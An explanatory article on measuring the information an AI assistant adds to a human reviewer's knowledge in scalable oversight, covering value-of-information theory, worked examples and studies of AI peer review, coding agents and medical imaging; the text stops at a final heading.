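# Measuring the Information an AI Assistant Adds to What a Human Reviewer Already Knew

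## Why helpfulness ratings do not show what a reviewer learned

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research about how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. The usual approach is to give the supervisors AI help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Some researchers prefer the name amplified oversight, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses for the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems, even ones that surpass human experts.

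The problem matters because developers train language models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that this training depends on people judging accurately, and that their feedback may become unreliable once models surpass them.

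In this research, the reviewer is the person who judges an AI system's output, for example by deciding whether a summary is faithful or a program does what it should. The reviewer is also called the overseer, rater or judge. The assistant is the AI system that helps the reviewer. It can be a separate model or the system under review, as when a programmer asks a coding agent to check the code it has just written.

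The help takes different forms. In chat, the reviewer asks the assistant questions and reads its replies. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* treats this as the trivial baseline for the field. In critique, the assistant writes out what is wrong with an output. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the reviewer decides between them. In evidence search, the assistant finds material relevant to a claim and the reviewer judges the claim.

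An AI assistant's help can be accurate and pleasant to use without telling the reviewer anything new. For example, a critique that lists four real errors is worth very little to a reviewer who had already found them.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Helpfulness ratings record reviewers' impressions of an assistant, which may depend as much on clear writing or a confident tone as on anything the reviewers learned. A company deciding whether to give its reviewers an assistant may still use these ratings because they are the easiest measure to collect. It only has to put a five-point scale at the end of the task and average the answers.

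The company could instead measure the accuracy of the assistant alone, as most benchmarks do, or the accuracy of the reviewer using the assistant. Assisted accuracy is much closer to what the company cares about, but it is hard to interpret on its own, because a reviewer who contributes nothing and accepts every verdict of a very accurate assistant will also be very accurate. Combining a person and a model also does not reliably beat using one of them alone. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

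Added information is how much the assistant's output could improve the reviewer's decisions beyond what the reviewer's own knowledge allows, if the reviewer used the output perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for this and illustrates it with X-rays. A model that mainly summarises an image the expert is already reading may help a non-expert but add almost nothing for the expert. A better benchmark score can therefore leave the expert no better off, because the model may have improved only at detecting what the expert sees anyway.

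Finally, realised benefit is how much reviewers' decisions improve when they have the assistant, which depends on how much of the new information they use. It can fall short of the added information because reviewers ignore good points or because the assistant talks them out of correct judgements.

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 200 outputs of an AI system, 100 flawed and 100 sound. Alone, the reviewer finds 60 of the 100 flaws. Two assistants, R (for redundant) and C (for complementary), also find 60 each. For simplicity, neither the reviewer nor the assistants raise false alarms. The reviewer had already found 54 of the flaws R finds, but only 30 of those C finds.

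The reviewer does not use either assistant perfectly. The reviewer is not convinced by some of the new flaws an assistant points out, and sometimes withdraws a correct flag when the assistant has raised no objection to the output.

| | With assistant R | With assistant C |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the reviewer finds alone | 60 | 60 |
| Flaws the assistant finds alone | 60 | 60 |
| Flaws that both find | 54 | 30 |
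| New flaws the assistant offers | 6 | 30 |
| New flaws the reviewer accepts | 4 | 20 |
| Correct flags the reviewer withdraws | 2 | 6 |
| Flaws the reviewer reports in the end | 62 | 74 |

R and C score the same on a benchmark, but the reviewer catches many more flaws with C, despite also withdrawing more correct flags. The table doesn't show which assistant the reviewer would call more helpful. It could well be R, because R keeps confirming what the reviewer already thinks, while C doesn't mention half the flaws the reviewer had found. This is a plausible guess about how people react.

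### A contest that AI reviews won

Scholarly peer review is a good place to see helpfulness ratings diverge from how much a reader learned, because its reviews are lists of criticisms and researchers have begun to collect AI and human reviews of the same papers. An author or editor reading such a list is in much the same position as a reviewer with an AI assistant, since both must judge a piece of work and weigh someone else's objections to it.

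*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty drafts before they go to a journal. Between 2019 and 2026, the experts wrote 134 reviews of the 124 manuscripts in the study. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high in quality. King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review every manuscript, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether the human or the AI review in each pair was better.

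The judge ranked the two reviews overall and in seven relevant areas, including methods, weaknesses and framing, and scored each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if the judge preferred it in both orders of presentation (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the judge's choice changed when the order was reversed (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

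A preference for machine prose does not easily explain these results. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. An audit of individual claims supports the same conclusion. It used AI reviews written without web access, from the same instructions the human experts had, and counted a claim as wrong when the manuscript contained evidence against it. EconoTimes reports that claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews (about 5%) and 152 of 956 for the human reviews (about 16%).

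The study is good evidence that the AI reviews read better to informed judges and made fewer false statements about the manuscripts. It provides very little evidence about novelty, because a win rate of 132 in 134 is compatible with almost any amount of overlap between the AI and human criticisms. An AI review that repeated every point in the human review more clearly and added nothing else would probably win its pair, but an author who already had the human review would learn nothing from it. An AI review that found a fatal flaw the human expert had missed, but covered everything else poorly, might lose even though it is the one the author most needs to see.

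Wins within separate areas hint at differences in content. A review that ranks higher on "weaknesses" may well contain weaknesses that the other review lacks, but it may also just explain the same ones more fully, and the ranking does not distinguish between these cases.

The editors who judged the reviews had not read the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that people who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or dedicated peer reviewers cannot really evaluate a review's scientific depth. Novelty is especially hard for them to judge, because they have little way of knowing whether a criticism took close study or would occur to anyone on a first read. In a later check that Dolan describes, King and Worthington gave the AI judge the full manuscript, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. This partly answers the objection,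 but the check still compared whole reviews.

These limits are not a fault in the study, because King and Worthington were asking whether AI could write better reviews than experts. They state that they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. Someone could use their material to measure how much the AI review adds to the human one, by breaking each pair of reviews into separate points and matching them. The ten manuscripts with two human reviews would give a first idea of how much two experts overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made a comparison like this on a different set of papers and found that roughly a quarter of the AI's criticisms had no similar human counterpart. Other preference ratings, such as those researchers collect for AI critiques of code, also do not show what a reviewer learned.

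The project page *CMU Paper Reviewer*, which presents an AI reviewing tool, criticizes earlier work for relying on proxies such as agreement with accept-or-reject decisions, which cannot show whether the AI's criticisms overlap with what humans flagged. This is a developer's description of the field and not a count of studies, so it does not establish how many evaluations fail to measure novelty.

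### Useful reviews that changed few minds

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and committee members about the AI reviews. Of the respondents, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Yet only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

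The AI reviews may still have contained something new. Biswas and colleagues also asked about novelty directly, and the answers were mixed. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones for raising points they had not previously considered, and 46.6% of the committee members agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Paper authors were less impressed, with 34.4% agreeing that the AI review raised important points the human reviews had omitted and 37.6% disagreeing.

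A committee member can learn something about a paper without changing their overall verdict on it, so the 13.8% doesn't measure added information either. The survey was also voluntary, and people with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to respond. The figures do show that people can answer differently when asked whether a review was useful and whether it changed what they think. But both answers are self-reports, and the survey could not show whether the changed evaluations were better.

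### Confident people, missed defects

Researchers can check self-reports by planting the errors themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who wrote short Python programs with a coding agent's help. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a "silent defect", an error the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

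In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. They missed 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was only slightly higher for programs whose defect they had fixed (4.30) than for the others (4.12). After seeing how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%, but their average confidence barely changed.

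Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 35 cases, the participant produced evidence that could reveal the defect, for instance by running a test that gave the wrong result. Participants did not always use this information. In five of those cases they looked at the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. The more common failure came earlier, when participants used checks too generic to expose the defect, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to "check" its own work.

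Besides their confidence, participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. These thoroughness ratings did provide some information, averaging 4.14 on tasks where participants caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. They were useful mainly for comparing one person's ratings across tasks. Someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily a more careful checker than someone who gave low ones, so an average across reviewers is hard to interpret.

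The study has three limits. The tasks were small, and the share of participants who resolved a defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants' confidence in their finished programs is also not quite the same as a rating of the agent's helpfulness, though a company that relied on either would have been badly misled about those 34 programs. Finally, everyone had to use the agent. Without a group that wrote the same programs unaided, the results show how often people caught the agent's mistakes, but not what the agent told them that they did not already know.

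## A definition of the information an assistant adds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* quantifies added information by treating the reviewer and the assistant as two sources of evidence about the same uncertain fact.

### Value as a reduction in loss

The definition has four parts. The state, Y, is the fact the reviewer is trying to get right, such as whether an output is flawed. The reviewer's knowledge, H, is everything relevant the reviewer brings to the decision, including training, experience and details noticed in the output. The assistant's signal, A, might be a verdict, a probability or a written critique. The loss function, L, measures how bad each decision is, given the true state. In the example of assistants R and C, the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. A hospital might assign a higher loss to missing a disease than to a false alarm.

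Someone who knows only the base rates has to make the same decision every time, because nothing distinguishes one output from another. Let L₀ be the average loss from the best such decision. Someone who also sees a signal S can vary the decision with the signal, and the value of S is how much this can reduce the average loss:

v(S) = L₀ − lowest average loss achievable with S

This value is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore S. The assistant's standalone value is v(A), the value of its signal to someone who knows only the base rates. The reviewer's knowledge has a value v(H), and the two together have a value v(A,H). Added information is the difference between these two values:

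v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

In the example, half of the 200 outputs are flawed, so a person who always answers "sound" is right 50% of the time. The reviewer alone gets 160 right (60 flaws and 100 sound outputs), or 80%, so v(H) is 30 percentage points. Each assistant alone also gets 80% right, so v(A) is 30 points for both.

With no false alarms, the best policy is to flag every output that either the reviewer or the assistant flagged. With R, this catches 66 flaws and brings accuracy to 83%. With C, it catches 90 and brings accuracy to 95%. The added information, v(A|H), is therefore 3 points for R and 15 points for C.

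These figures are upper limits. To reach them, a reviewer would generally have to know how reliable each source is and when the two tend to make the same mistakes, and few people know this.

### The same gains in bits

Accuracy does not measure how confident reviewers are. If they state probabilities instead of verdicts, they are commonly scored with log loss, which is larger the lower the probability they gave to the true state. Under log loss, v(A) is the mutual information between the assistant's signal and the state, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Added information is the conditional mutual information, I(Y;A|H), which measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows H. Under squared loss, which suits numerical states such as a quality score, the value of a signal is how much it reduces the variance of the state on average.

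Mutual information is a fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an output with probability p of being flawed, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each output in the example starts with 1 bit of entropy because it has an even chance of being flawed. A flag removes all the uncertainty, because there are no false alarms. Among the 140 outputs that the reviewer doesn't flag, 40 are flawed, so p is 2/7 and each has 0.863 bits left. The average over all 200 outputs is 0.604 bits.

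| Who is looking | Outputs with no flag | Flaws among them | Bits left for each of these | Average bits left over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 140 | 40 | 0.863 | 0.604 |
| Reviewer and R | 134 | 34 | 0.817 | 0.547 |
| Reviewer and C | 110 | 10 | 0.439 | 0.242 |

R adds 0.604 − 0.547 = 0.057 bits per output, and C adds 0.604 − 0.242 = 0.362 bits. Each has a standalone value of 1 − 0.604 = 0.396 bits.

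The result depends heavily on the choice of loss. C keeps half of its standalone value when measured in accuracy but about 92% of it when measured in bits, because log loss also rewards confidence that an unflagged output is sound. That confidence should be 71% for the reviewer alone and 91% for the reviewer with C.

Information theorists often prefer bits, and *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason. The paper requires that simplifying the state, without losing anything the signal bears on, should never raise the measured benefit of the signal. When the state has three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, apart from changes of scale. The result also covers a signal added to existing knowledge, where the only such measure is conditional mutual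 information. With just two states, such as flawed and sound, many measures qualify, including accuracy. A company that checks for flaws can therefore choose its measure by how it uses the judgements, and accuracy is enough if it acts on verdicts.

### Comparisons that hold for every loss

The idea is much older than AI assistants. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Schlaifer for the practice of valuing information by the expected monetary benefit of learning it before making a decision. Jiao and colleagues note that DeGroot's 1962 definition of the information in an experiment is equivalent to the reduction in loss used here.

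The statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare experiments without assuming a particular loss. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets people achieve any level of risk that the other does. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, states Blackwell's theorem in modern terms. One source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when someone could produce the second by garbling the first, meaning by adding noise without looking at the truth. In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

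The theorem implies that C is the better assistant for this reviewer in the example under any loss function. Randomly deleting about 27% of the combined flags from the reviewer and C would reduce the share of flaws caught from 90% to 66%, leaving the same information as the combined flags from the reviewer and R. Judged alone, R and C would tie under any loss function, because each catches 60% of flaws without false alarms.

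Real assistants are rarely this easy to rank. If one assistant finds more flaws and another raises fewer false alarms, possibly neither is a garbled version of the other. Which one adds more then depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false alarm.

### Substitutes and complements

Two sources are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if it raises it. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates this with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and neither reading alone shows how close they are.

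In the notation above, an assistant complements the reviewer when v(A|H) is greater than v(A). Measured by accuracy, R and C are both substitutes for the reviewer's knowledge, with v(A|H)/v(A) ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that this ratio can take any non-negative value.

The proof uses two constructions. In the first, the reviewer already has the assistant's signal in 90% of cases and knows nothing in the rest, so the assistant adds a tenth of its standalone value and the ratio is below 1. In the second, the assistant gives a good yes-or-no answer but reverses it whenever a coin lands heads, and only the reviewer sees the coin. The reviewer can undo the reversals, so v(A|H) stays the same however the coin is weighted. Anyone who can't see the coin learns less from the answer as the coin gets closer to fair, so v(A) shrinks towards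 zero and the ratio grows without limit.

The paper's medical cases show how this could happen in practice. For an expert, the redundant X-ray model has a ratio near zero. A very high ratio can occur with a rare disease. Suppose that 0.1% of patients have it, and that a doctor and an AI, using independent evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. In a million patients, the AI alone would flag 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are not, so a flagged patient has only about a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both the doctor and the AI flag a patient, the chance rises to about 83%, so the two flags together can change a treatment decision that neither could change alone.

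Even for a fixed reviewer and assistant, whether the assistant is a substitute or a complement can depend on the loss. An assistant that found 60 flaws, including all 40 that the reviewer in the example missed, would add 20 points of accuracy. It would add 30 on its own, so it is a substitute when measured by accuracy. But it would also remove all the reviewer's remaining uncertainty, which is worth 0.604 bits. This is more than its standalone value of 0.396 bits, so it is a complement when measured in bits.

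Whether one source raises or lowers the value of another can also depend on what people believe at the start. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, study two fixed sources with fixed payoffs. Seeing the first source raises the value of the second from 0.0625 to about 0.14 under one starting belief, but cuts it from 2.5 to about 0.09 under another. They prove that one source can reduce the value of another only if it can change the decision by itself. In the rare-disease case, a single flag cannot change the decision, so the two flags cannot be substitutes.

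For oversight, this means that a measurement made on a test set where half of the outputs are flawed may not carry over to deployment, where perhaps one in a thousand is flawed. Even if the reviewer and the assistant each spot flaws as well in deployment as on the test set, the amount of information each adds to what the other knows could be very different.

### What reviewers lose by imperfect use

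The realised benefit is the added information minus a behavioural penalty, which is the loss from using the assistant imperfectly. In the example, R raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 81%, and C raises it to 87%.

| In percentage points | Assistant R | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone value, v(A) | 30 | 30 |
| Added information, v(A\|H) | 3 | 15 |
| Behavioural penalty | 2 | 8 |
| Realised benefit | 1 | 7 |

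Rejected flaws and withdrawn flags account for four avoidable errors in 200 decisions with R and 16 with C. The penalty is four times as large with C, but C is much more useful. A small penalty is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is good, because the assistant may have provided little new information to waste.

The realised benefit can also be negative. If the reviewer had withdrawn five correct flags with R instead of two, the final count would have been 59 flaws, one fewer than without help.

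*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared loss and log loss, the penalty equals the average distance between the reviewer's decision and the decision a perfect user would make, measured by the loss itself. Accuracy is not in this family. The subtraction still works for accuracy, but counting the reviewer's departures from the best decision can overstate the penalty, because a reviewer who departs from it will sometimes be right by luck. In the example the count is exact, because no flag is ever wrong.

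The theorem also assumes that the reviewer, when working alone, makes the best possible use of H. Real reviewers get tired and skip steps. A standard reminder to test refunds contains no information about a particular program, but it could still lead a programmer to find a defect. The benefit over what the programmer would have done unaided would then be larger than the added information. An experiment can therefore find a benefit even when the assistant supplied no new information.

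### Overlap and double-counting

To study when assistance backfires, the paper adds a model of where the reviewer's and the assistant's knowledge comes from. The state is now a number, such as the true quality of an output, with many small independent cues about it. The reviewer and the assistant each see some of these cues and average the ones they see. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the assistant's cues that the reviewer already has. By a rough analogy, the overlap in the example is 54 out of 60, or 0.9, for R and 30 out of 60, or 0.5, for C.

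A reviewer who understood the overlap could discount the repeated evidence and would never do worse with the assistant. The paper considers a reviewer with correlation neglect, who treats the assistant's signal as independent when it is partly based on evidence the reviewer has already used. For example, a reviewer may suspect a summary because of one odd date, then become much more confident that it is wrong when the assistant objects to the same date. The paper cites experiments in which people made this mistake when combining information, as well as evidence from radiologists.

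The model describes the strength of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of the initial belief, τ_H that of the reviewer's signal, τ_A that of the assistant's signal, and T the sum of the three. With squared loss, the reviewer who neglects correlation has an average loss of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

If the signals were independent, λ would be zero and only 1/T would remain. The other term is the loss added by overlap, which reduces the amount of new information and causes shared information to be counted twice. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the reviewer alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the assistant alone.

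Comparing these losses gives three patterns. The thresholds below are for the case the paper plots, where τ₀ and τ_H are both 1.

| Overlap | As the assistant's precision rises from zero |
|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | The assisted reviewer does best up to about 1.55, then the assistant alone does |
| Intermediate (0.67) | The unaided reviewer does best up to 0.68, the assisted reviewer up to about 1.10, then the assistant alone |
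| High (0.85) | The unaided reviewer does best up to 1, then the assistant alone does |

Even a weak assistant helps when the overlap is below one half, but above that it does harm because it adds too little new evidence to make up for the double-counting. The high-overlap pattern, in which the assisted reviewer is never the best option, begins at 0.75 in this case.

An unaided reviewer has a loss of 0.500. Perfect use of an assistant with a precision of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.67 would reduce the loss to 0.491, so the assistant adds a little information. With correlation neglect, however, the loss rises to 0.511, so the reviewer makes worse decisions with the assistant than without it.

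The paper concludes that as AI improves, the assistant alone will eventually do better than a reviewer assisted by it, unless people learn to use it better. A reviewer who used the assistant perfectly would always do at least as well as the assistant alone, so in this model the only reason to remove the reviewer is that people use the assistant imperfectly. The exact thresholds depend on the model's bell-shaped distributions and simple averages, so they shouldn't guide decisions about yes-or-no judgements like those in the example.

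### Does overlap stay constant as AI improves?

The three patterns describe what happens as an assistant improves while overlap stays fixed. The paper justifies keeping overlap fixed by supposing that the AI can reach only part of the available evidence, and that each stronger model draws more cues at random from this same pool. If the reviewer knows 60% of the pool, about 60% of the cues any model draws will be familiar. Overlap would then be a property of the domain and stay roughly the same from one model generation to the next.

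Random drawing probably does not describe how models improve. They may learn obvious patterns before subtle ones, and if reviewers also notice the obvious patterns, overlap will start high and fall. Training on reviewers' ratings could instead raise overlap by rewarding models for points that reviewers recognise. Both mechanisms are speculative, but the paper has no measurements from successive models that could rule them out, and it leaves measuring overlap to future work.

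According to the paper, overlap can change if the pool of evidence grows or if reviewers change what they attend to. This is a large exception. For example, a coding assistant that gains the ability to run programs can get evidence that it could not have found by reading, however carefully.

The model also limits how long overlap can stay constant as the assistant improves. The assistant cannot share more cues with the reviewer than the reviewer has, so the overlap λ can be at most τ_H/τ_A. If the assistant becomes four times as precise as the reviewer, for example, overlap cannot exceed 25%. Overlap must therefore be low for assistants that far surpass their reviewers, which are the main concern of scalable oversight. However, if the reviewer has a lot of evidence that the assistant cannot reach, the assistant may use up the evidence available to it before it becomes good enough to replace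 the reviewer. A company should measure overlap again for each new assistant instead of reusing an old estimate.

### What counts as already known

The definition also has trouble with evidence the reviewer can already see. A reviewer with a program's full code has, in principle, everything needed to find a bug in it. If H included everything that code implies, an assistant that read only the same code could never add information, even by pointing out a bug the reviewer would have missed.

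*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, a message carries as much information encrypted as decrypted, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. Xu and colleagues instead measure how well an observer can predict something using only a limited set of methods. On this measure, decrypting a message creates usable information, and so can finding a bug in code that a reviewer has already read.

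*Conditional probing* (2021) applies this approach to information beyond a baseline. It measures how much better a limited predictor does with both the baseline and a new source than with the baseline alone. This is close to v(A|H), but it assumes a more realistic user instead of a perfect one.

For oversight, H should therefore mean what the reviewer has actually worked out, which in the example is the set of flags. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, using recorded decisions in place of the reviewer's knowledge. But a decision alone leaves out any suspicions the reviewer did not act on, so an assistant that merely confirms one of them can appear to have added more than it did.

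## Estimating added information from recorded decisions

To estimate added information, Guo and colleagues need three records for each output: the reviewer's decision, the assistant's signal and the correct answer. A company that already has labelled decisions, made before reviewers saw any AI help, can therefore run a new assistant on the same outputs without bringing the reviewers back. The estimate is called the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

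ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

D is the recorded decision and V is the signal. R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees what is in the brackets and knows how often each combination occurs with each correct answer. The formula has the same form as added information, v(A|H), but uses the recorded decision in place of the reviewer's knowledge.

The ideal decision-maker treats the reviewer's decision as evidence and doesn't have to follow it. If a reviewer got every verdict wrong, R(D) would be perfect, because the ideal decision-maker would reverse them all.

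### The calculation

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the correct answer from the reviewer's decision alone.
2. Fit another model that predicts it from the decision and the assistant's signal together.
3. For each output, choose the action with the highest expected payoff under each model.
4. Score both actions against the correct answer, and average the difference over all outputs.

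In the example of assistants R and C, the model based on verdicts alone gives an unflagged output a 29% chance of being flawed, so the best action is to pass it. Under the second model, the best action is to reject the output wherever the assistant raised a flag. The ACIV is 15 percentage points of accuracy for C and 3 for R.

These match the earlier values because the example treats the reviewer's flags as everything the reviewer knows. If the 200 outputs were a sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points for C and 2.4 points for R, and R's margin would be nearly as large as its estimate.

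Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level version, ILIV, which averages the gain over only the outputs where the signal took a particular value. C flags 60 outputs, and the reviewer had missed 30 of them, so a flag from C adds 0.5 correct verdicts on average, compared with 0.1 for a flag from R. For an assistant that reports probabilities, ILIV could show which reports are worth interrupting a reviewer for.

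### Overfitting and calibration

Verdicts are easy to model because they take only two values, but written critiques are much harder because no two are the same. A flexible model could memorise which critiques went with flawed outputs, which would make the critiques seem extremely informative. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, warn that this can make the ideal decision-maker's performance look perfect when it is not. They group similar signals and choose the grouping that works best on data kept out of the fitting. They also call for cross-validation, which means fitting the models on some outputs and scoring them on others.

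The models also have to be well calibrated, so that about 30% of the outputs given a 30% chance of a flaw are flawed. Otherwise the ideal decision-maker will act on the wrong probabilities. Guo and colleagues prove that miscalibration can lower the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error times the range of the payoff. This guarantee is fairly weak for small effects. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a calibration error of 0.02 could lower the estimate by 4 percentage points, which is more than R adds.

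In practice, the choice of model also affects the estimate. When Guo and colleagues estimated the information in a set of chest X-rays with three standard kinds of model, their estimates ranged from 0.076 to 0.108. The most accurate model, a neural network, gave the lowest estimate, and the best-calibrated model gave the highest.

### Does a higher estimate mean more help?

In a preregistered experiment with 421 participants, Guo and colleagues tested whether ACIV predicts which AI model helps people more. Each participant guessed the sale prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that participants could make little use of them.

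One AI model used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Their average errors were almost equal, at 14.30% and 14.51%, but their ACIVs were 6.5 × 10⁸ and 3.7 × 10⁸ in squared dollars. At the rate the study paid for accuracy, these ACIVs are worth bonuses of about 22 cents and 12 cents.

Some participants saw the prediction with no explanation. Others saw it with a standard SHAP explanation, which lists how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted price. The rest saw the SHAP explanation with highlights on the features that gave the model a lot of information people lacked. The researchers identified these features using ILIV and guesses from an earlier group.

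| Fall in average error, in percentage points | Higher-ACIV model | Lower-ACIV model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP explanation | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP explanation with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

The evidence is weak for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the model with more complementary information helped people more. The 95% intervals for all participants overlap (5.99 to 6.50 and 5.68 to 6.24), and the test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.555. Without highlights, the lower-ACIV model did slightly better. The evidence is stronger that highlights made the higher-ACIV model more useful, with a p-value of 0.002 against the plain SHAP explanation. Participants seem to have needed help to find the extra information.

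Participants in the table also improved by more than the supposed maximum, since the ACIVs in the same units were only 4.61 and 2.00 percentage points. This is possible because ACIV measures the gain over the best use anyone could make of the participants' guesses, whereas the improvement is the gain over the guesses themselves. If people habitually guess too low for large houses, for example, the ideal decision-maker corrects this before seeing the AI's prediction. An AI model that only corrects this habit can therefore help people a lot while having a low ACIV.

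Guo and colleagues also looked at a public dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence in yes-or-no answers before and after seeing an AI model's confidence.

| Task | ACIV (squared error) | Fall in people's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The two tasks with the highest ACIVs also had the largest improvements, but of the other two, the one with the lower ACIV improved more. Four tasks are too few to show how well ACIV predicts improvement, especially since the tasks differ in many other ways.

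*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies a similar measure to two earlier experiments on AI explanations. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations held almost no information beyond people's unaided judgements, and they barely changed accuracy. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The explanations held new information, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the gain probably came from something other than the information in the explanations.

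An estimate near zero may therefore be more useful in practice than a high one. It gives a company reason to doubt an assistant before paying for a trial, while a high estimate shows only that the assistant offers information reviewers could use.

### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to existing records. In one analysis, they compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. They measured added information on a scale from the payoff of someone who knew only the base rate to that of someone who had the reports and all five models' predictions. Every model added at least 20% of this range to what the reports provided. The reports also added information to every model's predictions.

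A Vision Transformer added more information than the other models under every payoff function tested, from those that penalize missed cases heavily to those that penalize false alarms. A hospital could therefore prefer it without first deciding which error is worse.

The 20% figure may be too high because software had reduced each radiologist's report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain, and the method treats everything else in the report as unknown to the radiologist.

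The other analysis used an experiment in which 5,524 people estimated the probability that a video was a deepfake, saw an AI model's prediction, and could then revise their estimate. On a similar scale, the AI predictions held about 65% of the available information value, the unaided judgements about 15%, and the assisted judgements only about 30%.

Someone with both the unaided judgements and the AI predictions could do at least as well as someone with the predictions alone, so the AI could have added at least 50 percentage points of the scale (65 minus 15). The assisted judgements gained only 15 points, so at most three tenths of what the AI could have added reached people's final answers. The method makes the best possible use of whatever people reported, so poorly chosen percentages don't explain the loss.

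The analysis also suggests that people were missing information about flicker. Knowing whether a video contained a flickering face would have improved their unaided judgements more than it would have improved the AI's predictions, presumably because the AI model already detected flicker. Seeing the AI's prediction only slightly reduced this gap, so an assistant that pointed out the flicker might have helped more than one that gave a number.

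### A test for whether there is any new information

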